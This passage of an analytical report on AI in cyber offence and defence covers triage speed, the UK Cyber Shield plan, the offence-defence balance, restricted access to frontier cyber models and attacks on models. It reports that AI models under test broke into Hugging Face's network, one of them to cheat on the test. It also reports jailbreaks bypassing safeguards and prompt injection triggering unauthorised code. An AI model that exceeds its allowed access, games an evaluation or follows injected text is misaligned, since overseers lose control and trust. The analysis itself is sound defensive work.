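Comparing averages understates the benefit of faster triage, because some intruders take much longer than 29 minutes to break out. This illustration assumes that breakout times follow an exponential distribution with an average of *m* minutes, so short times are common and long ones increasingly rare. A defender who takes *t* minutes to contain an intruder then does so before breakout in a share e^(−*t*/*m*) of cases. The table starts with an organisation that spends 30 minutes on triage and another 30 on containment.

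| Change | Total response time | Average breakout time | Intruders contained before breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 29 minutes | 13% |
| Instant triage | 30 minutes | 29 minutes | 36% |
| Containment in 5 minutes | 35 minutes | 29 minutes | 30% |
| Instant triage and containment in 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 29 minutes | 84% |
| Better prevention, same slow response | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 61% |

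Instant triage nearly triples the share of intruders contained in time, but only to just over a third. It helps much more when containment is also fast, which is a good reason to automate containment wherever a mistake would do little harm. The real distribution may be different, and a late response is still worthwhile if it comes before the intruder has reached anything important. Hutchins accepts that any gain in speed makes attackers less successful, as long as accuracy doesn't suffer.

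His main recommendation is to make it harder to move through the network, because speed doesn't help an intruder who has no usable password and no route to another machine. One Windows feature keeps stored login details where an intruder on the machine can't reach them. Another gives every machine a different administrator password, so that stealing one doesn't give access to the rest. Firewall rules can stop office computers from connecting directly to each other, which they rarely need to do.

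These measures face the same political problems that Chismon describes. Hutchins acknowledges that executives often see them as expensive, slow and disruptive. But staff can test a firewall rule and introduce it on a quiet weekend, whereas during an attack they may have to decide within minutes. Prevention therefore lets people make many of the difficult decisions carefully, before an attack.

Hutchins wrote before AISI reported that two newer models had broken into its well-protected Zero Energy range in every completed run. Good preventive measures can evidently fail against such models, so an organisation also needs people or software that can respond to an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about five hours, so a team that acted on its alerts would probably have time to step in.

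### The plan for a national Cyber Shield

Those building automated defences argue that people will soon be too slow, even if they handle alerts well. The NCSC expects attackers to become able to launch attacks that carry out every stage of an intrusion autonomously, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Such attacks would leave defenders less time to detect and respond to each one, and could overwhelm them.

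In response, the agency has proposed Cyber Shield, a national defence system that it first mentioned in April 2026 and is developing with the UK's science and technology department. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes pairs of AI agents working across critical infrastructure. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks in real time. The organisations that own the systems would stay in control of the agents.

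The plan has six parts, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*. The agents must be reliable and able to explain themselves, and agents at different organisations need a secure way to cooperate. They would find and deal with vulnerabilities automatically, share what they learn about threats, scan important British networks, and act quickly across the country, for example by blocking known malicious web domains. Some of this scanning already exists, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC says parts of the plan need significant research progress.

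Blocking a malicious domain does well on some of Chismon's tests because it is easy to reverse and the result is fairly predictable if the domain really is malicious. But a national block has an enormous reach. Sharing warnings between organisations makes the correct ones much more valuable, but it also makes mistakes much more harmful. If an agent at one organisation mistakes a legitimate payment service for part of an attack and shares that conclusion, hundreds of others might block the service at once.

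AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces a joint article with the NCSC, names three uses for AI: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Most of the practical work made public so far concerns the first use. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, for example, AISI staff spent two weeks testing whether models could find set-up errors in AISI's own cloud systems. Those systems were live, but finding an error is much safer than letting an agent change the set-up by itself.

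Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, admits that Cyber Shield "faces significant delivery challenges". Security specialists who spoke to Computer Weekly broadly agreed. Michael Adjej of Illumio expects old equipment and slow patching to stop many organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked what would happen to the findings from large-scale scans. Both work for security companies, but their doubts fit the results of the government's code pilot, where the agents produced findings faster than people could check them.

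Chismon, who works for the NCSC, the agency building Cyber Shield, warns that AI defence is not ready to rely on. In Chismon's view, the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use is still unsolved. The NCSC promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence, and in October it added a chapter on AI to its research problem book. It plans to test Cyber Shield first with network defenders in government and critical sectors, and has set no date for a working system.

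## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

AI makes both attackers and defenders more capable, and neither theory nor evidence suggests that it favours the same side in every situation. A software maker that searches its own code thoroughly with AI may get ahead of attackers, but customers who are slow to install the resulting fixes may become easier to attack.

### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance is what an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The idea comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it by comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an army needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1.

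Cyberattacks are much harder to quantify. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, mentions cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million. He adds that the balance can also refer to the damage attackers do, the influence a threat gives them, or the inconvenience defenders put up with. If a hospital shuts down an online service it can't protect, patients lose something useful even though nobody has attacked.

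These measures can give different results. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) reports that the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom. It failed as a way of making money, but its victims lost about 16,000 times what they paid in ransom.

### What happens when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance often changes when both sides double their spending, although a single ratio such as 3 to 1 implies that it stays the same. Their simplest example is a wall along a border. An attacker can go round half a wall, so the second half is worth much more to the defender than the first.

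They apply the same reasoning to the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. If the two search independently, the defender has missed each of the attacker's flaws with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is therefore:

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

When attackers and defenders both put little effort into finding security flaws, they are unlikely to find the same ones, so more searching by both sides gives the attacker more flaws that the defender has missed. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has few left to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It applies to AI because better tools have much the same effect as more effort.

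The formula also gives a more exact version of the maxim that an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a program has 100 flaws and the defender has found *D* of them, an attacker must find 100/(100 − *D*) flaws on average to get one that the defender has missed. That is two if the defender has found 50, and ten if the defender has found 90. Each flaw the defender finds raises this number, but the attacker still has to find fewer flaws than the defender until the defender has found about 99 of the 100.

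### A toy calculation

The table below uses a hypothetical program with 100 flaws, in which attackers and defenders each independently find the same share *x* of them. The second column gives the number of flaws that only the attacker knows, 100*x*(1 − *x*), assuming that every fix reaches every user at once.

In the third column, users install only half of the defender's fixes, so the attacker can also use half of the flaws that both sides have found. The total is then 100*x*(1 − *x*/2). In the last column, the attacker also learns about every flaw the defender fixes, because the fix reveals it.

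| Share of flaws each side finds | Only the attacker knows | Usable if users install half the fixes | Usable if fixes also reveal flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 14 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 54 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If users install every fix instantly, the number of flaws attackers can use peaks when each side finds half of all flaws, and falls to zero by the time both find them all. If users install only half the fixes, the number never falls, however good the search becomes. If they install more than half, it eventually falls as search improves. For example, a user who installs 90% of fixes would face 27.5 usable flaws when both sides find half, but only 10 when both find them all.

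A condition in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model explains the difference. Defenders gain in the end only if covering a weak point stops almost all attacks there. Finding a flaw doesn't stop attacks if the fix never reaches the machine. They expect missile defence to favour attackers at every scale for a similar reason. Some interceptors always miss, so if both sides launch twice as many missiles, twice as many get through.

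The calculation depends on several other assumptions:

- **The two searches are independent.** If both sides used the same model and found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have none to itself. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite research suggesting that human researchers rarely rediscover each other's flaws, but expect that automated tools might overlap more. That would favour defenders, though with half the fixes missing, attackers could still use 45 flaws at the 90% level.
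- **The number of flaws is fixed.** Lohn expects AI to produce more code, and more complicated code, for defenders to protect. If new flaws appear faster than defenders find old ones, they may never reach the right-hand side of the curve.
- **Both sides make the same effort.** A defender who stays at 10% while attackers go from 10% to 90% would see the number of attacker-only flaws rise from 9 to 81.
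- **All flaws are equally useful, and users install fixes at random.** Sensible administrators install the most urgent fixes first, so the real danger should be lower than the count suggests.

The model also leaves out stolen passwords and deceptive messages, which are among the most common ways into a network. An intruder with an employee's password can log in even if the software has no flaws.

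Mozilla searched Firefox for flaws twice, finding 22 the first time and then 271 with a stronger model. If all 271 were already there during the first search, that search found less than 8% of the combined total, and nobody knows how many flaws the stronger model missed. This suggests that defenders using the best public model of early 2026 were probably still in the range where extra effort by both sides helps attackers.

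### Why attackers may gain first

The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, because attack work is easier to speed up. Attackers can find flaws or develop exploits faster without anyone else's cooperation, whereas defence depends on the coordination and caution that the NCSC's Dave Chismon describes.

The Academies think defenders could eventually gain a lasting advantage by replacing occasional checks with continuous ones. An organisation now might test its systems once a year, scan for known flaws every month and investigate intrusions when they happen. AI could combine these into one process that uses a constantly updated picture of the network. If there was an unusual login on one machine, for example, the AI could immediately check which flaws that machine has and which other machines it can reach. Attackers would find this hard to copy because they can't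 see the whole network.

Paul England, who co-wrote the consultation, called the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" in the accompanying news release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026). England said the main task was to shorten the time before defenders catch up. Nadya Bliss, another co-author, warned that security would keep getting less attention than new capabilities unless incentives changed.

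The Academies base part of this on the early internet. In the late 1990s companies connected their computers much faster than they learned to protect them, partly because new features are easier to demonstrate than security. Major incidents eventually led to safer programming, a security profession, reporting rules and cyber insurance. The comparison shows that defenders can adapt, but that they may do so only after a lot of damage. It doesn't establish that they will catch up this time, when attackers' tools are improving every few months.

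The rest of the case is expert judgement about how attack and defence work, supported by published research. The Academies give no dates for the near or long term, so both a bad year for defenders and a later recovery would fit the forecast. They also say there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber capabilities, which makes the forecast harder to check.

The near-term warning would look mistaken if attackers' use of AI kept spreading but the number of successful intrusions and the resulting losses stayed flat. The long-term hope would look doubtful if organisations with continuous AI defences suffered as many serious intrusions as similar organisations without them.

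The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts short-term opportunities for offence and a long-term advantage for defence. A September 2025 report by Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that AI had historically helped defenders respond to new threats at scale, but Withers thought more autonomous systems could tip the balance towards attackers (CNAS, 2025). His history and the early-internet comparison can both be right, because spam filters and malware detectors improved for years without making companies quick to repair their systems.

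### Which advances help which side

Lohn's paper collects nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then considers how AI would affect each. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer, because AI strengthens some arguments on both sides and weakens others. The table gives some of the clearest cases.

| If AI gets better at... | It mainly helps | Reason |
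|---|---|---|
| Following standard security guidance unsupervised | Smaller defenders | The steps are often simple, but there are too many for a small team |
| Testing updates before installation | Defenders | Installing a patch usually takes much longer than writing it |
| Finding flaws in hardware | Attackers | A fix may be slow to arrive or make the machine slower |
| Preparing an attack quickly | Attackers | Defenders get less warning |
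| Designing software with mathematical proofs of security | Defenders | Attackers can't break the software directly if the proof's assumptions hold |

The first of these could matter a great deal. One set of security guidance from NIST is almost 500 pages long, and a small water company has nobody with time to apply it all. AI that could do this work reliably would bring the security of ordinary organisations closer to that of large companies that employ specialists around the clock. Some might become harder to attack than those companies, because they have fewer systems to protect.

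Defenders may also be able to use stronger AI during an intrusion. They can run a large model on their own computers and give it as much data as they like. An intruder who runs a model on the victim's machines, or sends large amounts of data to one elsewhere, risks being detected. This advantage doesn't apply to work attackers do before an intrusion, such as searching open-source code for flaws.

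#### Several layers of defence

One of the nine arguments for defenders is that attackers usually have to get past several protections. An intruder might need to avoid a firewall, install a program without triggering antivirus software, and then move data without looking suspicious. Layering protections in this way is called defence in depth, but its value can fall quickly if AI makes attackers slightly better at every step.

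Suppose a network has five independent layers and an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each one. The attacker gets through all five about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each layer to 90%, the attacker succeeds 59% of the time. Even if the chance stays at 50%, 20 separate attempts would give a 47% chance of at least one success. But these attempts would also give the defender many more chances to detect the attacker and block the machines they are using, which is one reason Lohn doubts that a greater number of attacks only helps offence.

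Lohn seems to have become more worried about this after Anthropic disclosed the Chinese-linked espionage campaign of 2025. Lohn argued in an article that December that adaptive, large-scale AI attackers threatened defence in depth, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). AISI's Zero Energy results a year later make the concern more plausible, although that range had no human defenders, and layered defences are partly meant to give people time to respond.

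#### How well the analysis has aged

Lohn's 2025 paper is based on a review of earlier arguments and structured reasoning about how AI might change them. Lohn calls the individual assessments preliminary. At the time, AI was often too unreliable to work on its own, so the paper describes more advanced levels as possibilities: first AI that is reliable and independent, then AI that matches experts, and finally AI limited only by mathematics and physics.

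In tests of attacking ability, the best models have reached at least the first of these levels, and in some tasks the second. The same models could probably do much of the routine security work that Lohn hoped would help small organisations. But an attacker can start using them immediately, while a small organisation has to connect them to its systems, decide what they may change and deal with any disruption.

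Lohn makes no overall forecast, so no single result could refute the paper, but its individual claims are easier to test. For example, the idea that AI levels the field for small organisations would look wrong if capable AI became cheap and widely available but they still left as many known weaknesses open as before. The autumn 2026 attacks on long-known weaknesses suggest that any levelling had not gone far by then.

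### Organisations that fall behind

Murphy and Stone think the usual debate overlooks most companies. They distinguish leading-edge organisations, which can spend heavily on security and adopt new methods quickly, from trailing-edge organisations, which have old systems and few security staff and are slow to adopt new defences. AI's potential to help defenders makes little difference to a trailing-edge organisation that doesn't use AI.

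There are many such organisations. In a 2025 British government survey cited by Murphy and Stone, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. These figures can't be put straight into the toy calculation, because a business with an update policy may not have installed every update, but they do make the calculation's assumption of missing fixes more realistic.

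#### Why attackers used to leave them alone

Many poorly protected companies have escaped serious attacks because there were too few skilled attackers to target everyone. Murphy and Stone add that attackers risk arrest, and that investigators can often recognise a group by its habits or reused code. AI could weaken all of these limits on attackers by doing more of the work, helping people with little skill, and leaving fewer clues to who was behind an attack.

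*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack (2026)* adds that even agents without expert skill can make unusual or custom-built systems worth attacking, because failed attempts cost little. Lohn is less sure that AI will help attackers avoid identification, since investigators can use AI too, and clues such as motives and intercepted communications will remain.

Faster exploits make slow patching more dangerous. Murphy and Stone report that one of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to produce working exploits for several serious, publicly known flaws within hours. A fix can also draw attention to similar mistakes in nearby code. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and days later Chinese state hackers began using a similar, unpatched flaw.

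#### Knowing about a problem and fixing it

Equifax, an American credit reporting agency, learned of a serious flaw in March 2017 and patched most of the affected systems within days, but staff missed one old web application. Attackers started exploiting it in May, and the company took about eleven weeks to notice and stop them. They stole records on roughly 148 million Americans. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its systems, but it had not done so.

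AI might have prevented this. Murphy and Stone accept that it could keep an inventory by examining network traffic, and would probably have found the forgotten application. They also expect AI to help software suppliers fix flaws, which benefits the suppliers' customers. Eventually, they expect it to give well-equipped defenders a decisive advantage in spotting intruders on their own networks. But they doubt whether trailing-edge organisations will install these tools, because each has a different mixture of old and custom-built systems.

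Some companies also depend on suppliers who are slow to release fixes. After the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, many website owners updated their servers quickly, but owners of industrial equipment containing the same code had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test the software. Owners whose manufacturer had gone out of business never got a fix.

#### Why companies may wait too long

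A company may have had good financial reasons for spending little on security. Suppose better protection costs $50,000 a year and would prevent breaches that cost $500,000 each. If the company has a 5% chance of a breach each year, its expected loss is $25,000, which is less than the protection costs. If cheaper attacks raise the chance to 15%, the expected loss rises to $75,000 and the protection becomes worth buying.

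But the company can't become secure as soon as the calculation changes. When Equifax was attacked, it had spent two years on a security modernisation plan and had still missed several of the plan's main goals. If many companies start at once, they will also compete for the same scarce specialists. And the $500,000 leaves out harm to other people, such as customers whose stolen details let someone impersonate them, so a decision that is sensible for the company can still be bad for others.

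#### How strong the evidence is

The survey figures are good evidence that many firms neglect basic protections, and the Equifax breach and WannaCry are good evidence that slow patching can be disastrous. But the most important part of the argument is that AI makes neglected firms worth attacking, and neither case shows this. Equifax was an obvious target because it held valuable data on almost half the American population, and WannaCry spread automatically without AI.

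The economic reasoning is stronger now than in 2025, because attackers have cheap AI tools and are using them against familiar weaknesses. But there is no count of victims by size and level of protection. Publicly known cases are a poor substitute, because an attack on a small manufacturer is less likely to make the news than one on the European Commission. Insurance claims would be more useful. Murphy and Stone's main prediction would be wrong if AI-assisted attacks became common but claims from small, poorly protected firms rose no faster than claims from well-protected ones.

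### The advantage of looking first

Those who expect defenders to gain usually point out first that a company can examine its own code before anyone else sees it. It can also monitor its own network and change the system if it finds a problem. Lohn lists control over this "digital terrain" first among the defensive advantages.

Fixing flaws before release makes a large difference in the toy calculation. Suppose a software maker removes 80 of the 100 flaws before releasing the program. If both sides then find 90% of the remaining 20 and users install half the fixes, attackers can use about 10 flaws instead of 49.5. Flaws removed before release need no patch, so customers who are slow to install updates benefit as much as those who install them quickly.

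Large companies have begun to use AI to find flaws in software before it is released. Murphy and Stone give the example of Google, which used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the affected version came out. Mosk's study of companies with early access to Mythos Preview is the best evidence that AI helps software makers find more flaws in their own products, though the study found no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited.

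The benefit is much smaller for software already in use. Murphy and Stone pointed out in 2025 that most of the code companies run had already been written, and that AI was worse at restructuring old code than at writing new code. Models have improved much since then, but people still have to test and install the updated software. Companies that use AI to write more software may also create new flaws faster, even if each line is safer.

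Looking first at the network has also had some success. The Irregular Warfare Initiative describes a case in which an AI model being tested broke into the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. AI agents helped the company detect the intrusion almost immediately. However, the model still got in, and a technology company with its own AI agents is not typical.

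Defenders also can't always keep their tools to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI for finding vulnerabilities can help attackers too, and treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question. A company that searches its program for vulnerabilities before release avoids much of this problem because attackers don't yet have the program. But attackers can run the same search on old code that anyone can download.

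The prediction that attackers will run out of flaws as defenders fix them can be tested. In products that companies have searched repeatedly with strong AI, each new search should find fewer serious flaws, and attackers should exploit fewer flaws that the makers didn't know about. If each stronger model keeps finding as many as the last, either the products contain many more flaws than defenders hoped or new code keeps adding them.

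## Does limiting access to the strongest models help?

Defenders gain an advantage by searching for flaws first, but only while attackers lack an equally good tool. AI developers and the US government have tried to prolong that period by limiting who can use the strongest models for security work. These limits have given defenders a few extra months, which may not be enough time for fixes to reach everyone who needs them.

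### How developers limit access

Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, through Project Glasswing. It now offers its strongest model in two versions, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "the same underlying model". Fable 5.2 is open to all customers, but its safeguards block or weaken its help with risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that need that help for legitimate work can apply for Mythos 5.2. By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

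Restricting the top model isn't enough, because cheaper models catch up with it. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to a small set of vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. So the safeguards on Opus 5.5 now matter at least as much as the limits on Mythos 5.1 did.

OpenAI's equivalent programme is called Daybreak. In April 2026 the company was shifting from restricting what its models could do to checking who used them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In August it divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents, and Daybreak Red is for advanced research and authorised attacks on an organisation's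 own systems.

The tiers greatly affect what a model will do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as developing exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red customers, completed 95% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2% with Blue access, so Blue is little use to a team that has to prove a flaw is exploitable.

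OpenAI's policy was originally more open than Anthropic's, but it has since become stricter, and the two companies now treat their strongest models in much the same way. According to OpenAI's current help page, Blue access doesn't change the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers need Red access for that, which individuals can't apply for, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval in addition to Red.

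Developers can also give customers a model's results without giving them direct access to the model. Since August, some business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code and get a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Sharing only the results is a sensible way to reach more defenders, though a detailed description of an unpatched flaw could still help an attacker.

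A developer can also delay a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for several weeks, partly to make it safer, and then gave only a handful of partners access to its full cyber abilities, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026).

### Can safeguards tell attackers from defenders?

An attacker and a defender may ask a model for the same thing, such as a test of whether a flaw is exploitable, so strict safeguards block both. In one OpenAI test, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini notes that Astra may also refuse legitimate requests.

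Hugging Face had this problem in July, when OpenAI models under test broke into its systems. The company tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but they refused its requests, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Vetted access would have helped only if Hugging Face had obtained it before the attack. Small organisations that have never needed such help are unlikely to have applied for it.

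Safeguards also fail when users find a "jailbreak", a way to make a model ignore them. One such technique led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That is a good result against one known technique, but it doesn't show how well the filter would block new ones.

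Attackers can also buy access. The NCSC has warned of illegal resellers, but nobody has published how many accounts they sell or how many of those have reduced safeguards. A resold Mythos or Daybreak Red account would be much more dangerous than an ordinary one, which still has the usual safeguards. OpenAI forbids resale, monitors use and has required individual Daybreak members to log in with a physical security key since September. These measures make it harder to steal or share an account, but a dishonest employee at an approved company might still sell access.

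### How far behind are open models?

Even perfect safeguards on closed models would lose much of their value once an open-weight model could do the same work. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall downloaded copies.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute warned that open models might not match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, and at first they did not. Later that month, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well behind. It took full control in none of 41 exploit tasks, whereas the best closed models averaged about 20, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

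The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares this open model, whose weights came out in November, with Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts each are too few to show which is better. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

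Neither model broke into Zero Energy, the harder range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved, so the strongest closed models are still ahead. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. This fits the NCSC's forecast.

Other estimates are similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's analyst Barry ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as the best open model on the group's cyber index. In May, Epoch AI put open models' average lag in general ability at four months. Open models may therefore be slightly further behind in hacking than in other work, though the two indexes use different tests and cover different periods.

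Anthropic thinks the head start from Mythos Preview is over. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September that similarly capable models "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was judging a competitor, and the comparison favours its own products. But AISI's experience with Kimi also suggests that the developers of open models aren't doing much to prevent misuse.

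The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models reportedly did not cover open models as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What a head start is worth

Defenders benefit fully from a head start only if they finish their work before attackers get a similar model. They have to find a flaw, write a fix and install it. The time available for the last step is:

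time to install = lag of open models − time to find the flaw − time to write the fix

The lag is roughly four to seven months. For the time it takes to write fixes, Mosk cites research that found zero-days stay unpatched for a median of 9 days after someone detects an attack. The mean is 34 days because a few fixes take much longer than the rest. Software makers hurry to fix flaws that attackers are already using, so other flaws probably take longer.

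The figures for installing updates are much weaker. Public vulnerability records don't cover installation, and the British survey covers businesses' update policies, not which updates they installed.

The table therefore includes three speeds for installing the fix. Assuming that finding a flaw and writing the fix take 30 days each, 60 days of a four-month lag or 150 days of a seven-month lag remain for installation. If half of the unpatched machines get the fix every *h* days, the share protected after *t* days is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*).

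| Time for half the machines to get the fix | Protected after a four-month lag | Protected after a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 94% | Over 99% |
| 60 days | 50% | 82% |
| 180 days | 21% | 44% |

Even the shorter lag is enough for users who install patches quickly, but three extra months still leave more than half of the slowest group's machines exposed. The time to write the fix also matters. If it took 90 days, the usual limit for keeping a reported flaw private, a four-month lag would leave no time for installation.

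The table is also too optimistic because it counts users as safe until attackers have a model as strong as the restricted one. A patch can reveal the flaw to attackers much sooner. Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A weaker model might take longer or fail, but it doesn't have to match Mythos to be dangerous. Restricting access therefore protects users more while defenders are searching for flaws than in the weeks after a patch comes out.

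The length of the head start also depended on when a defender got access, and the organisations that most needed extra time mostly got the least. GLM-5.3 was out by 17 September, when CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published an assessment of it. Glasswing's launch partners had received Mythos Preview at least 163 days earlier. The organisations that joined on 2 June had 107 days, and the business customers who could scan their code with Mythos 5 from 21 August had 27. Counting instead to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November would give each group about two more months.

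The National Academies similarly conclude that limits on models and on exports of the hardware that runs them may slow the spread of the strongest attack tools and give defenders time. Such limits are unlikely to be comprehensive or to last, because capable models spread in many ways, so the Academies expect long-term security to depend more on resilience. This fits the calculation, in which getting users to install fixes in 15 days instead of 60 protects more machines than extending the lag from four months to seven.

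### Who goes without

Anthropic chose large American companies as its launch partners because their software runs on many other people's machines. This was a reasonable way to protect many users at once, including those at small firms. But a better-tested browser doesn't help a small firm when the flaw is in its own custom-built software. Anthropic has tried to narrow this gap with wider access to scanning and $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

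The company's terms exclude firms controlled from China or Russia. Mosk compares this to an export control, although a private company imposes it. The excluded firms include Huawei and Lenovo, which sell equipment around the world. If the restriction means they find fewer flaws in their own products, it will leave some customers exposed in the countries it is meant to protect.

Open models can help defenders who have no access to the restricted ones. After Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 against an intruder, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points are plausible, since Hugging Face is a technology company that could use an open model in an emergency, and few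 hospitals could.

### When another country controls access

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Fable 5 was back by 1 July, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government approved it.

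The order had an obvious drawback as security policy, because it took the models away from defenders, including American ones, as well as from potential attackers. It also showed other countries that they can't count on access to an American model in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski regard losing access mostly as a future danger, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings that an organisation can fix without frontier AI. The danger grows as defenders rely more on the models.

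Few countries can solve the problem by building their own frontier model. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, regional cooperation, and running models on domestic computers. In a commentary for RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan proposes a British-controlled platform that can switch between models. It would send ordinary work to the best commercial system and keep sensitive code on local systems. This would also stop any one foreign supplier from seeing everything.

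Both proposals rely partly on open-weight models, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that a country runs itself. But these models also shorten the head start that restricted release is supposed to give defenders. If the United States managed to stop capable open models from spreading, defenders would have more time to prepare, but its allies would be without their best substitute for American models the next time Washington cut them off.

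## What makes AI models themselves open to attack?

Developers use vetted access and safeguards to stop people from using a strong model to attack others, but organisations that use a model must also consider attacks on the model itself. Some of the risk comes from flaws in the ordinary software that every AI product contains. The rest comes from the model, which learns its behaviour in training, so there is usually no faulty line of code to correct.

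### The software and the model

An AI agent needs conventional software to gather text for the model, read the model's reply, and run the tools called for in the reply, such as a web search or a database. Any part of this software can contain ordinary bugs, which programmers can fix with patches.

In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two such flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) explains that the flaws were in the step that turns the model's output into tool use, and that they allowed prompt injection to trigger unauthorised code. Fixing the framework can stop that code from running, but the model may still follow an attacker's text, which lets the attacker misuse any tools the agent legitimately has.

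An AI model is a file of numbers called parameters, or weights, often many billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Habits such as refusing a dangerous request or ignoring orders in a stranger's email depend on huge numbers of parameters at once, so no single parameter controls them. A developer who finds a bad habit can train the model on more examples of the right behaviour. That usually makes the bad behaviour rarer, but it can also change how the model behaves elsewhere, and nobody can confirm that the problem has gone by reading the new numbers.

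Attacks on models differ mainly in what the attacker controls.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | An image, recording or file that the model has to classify | The model gives the wrong answer |
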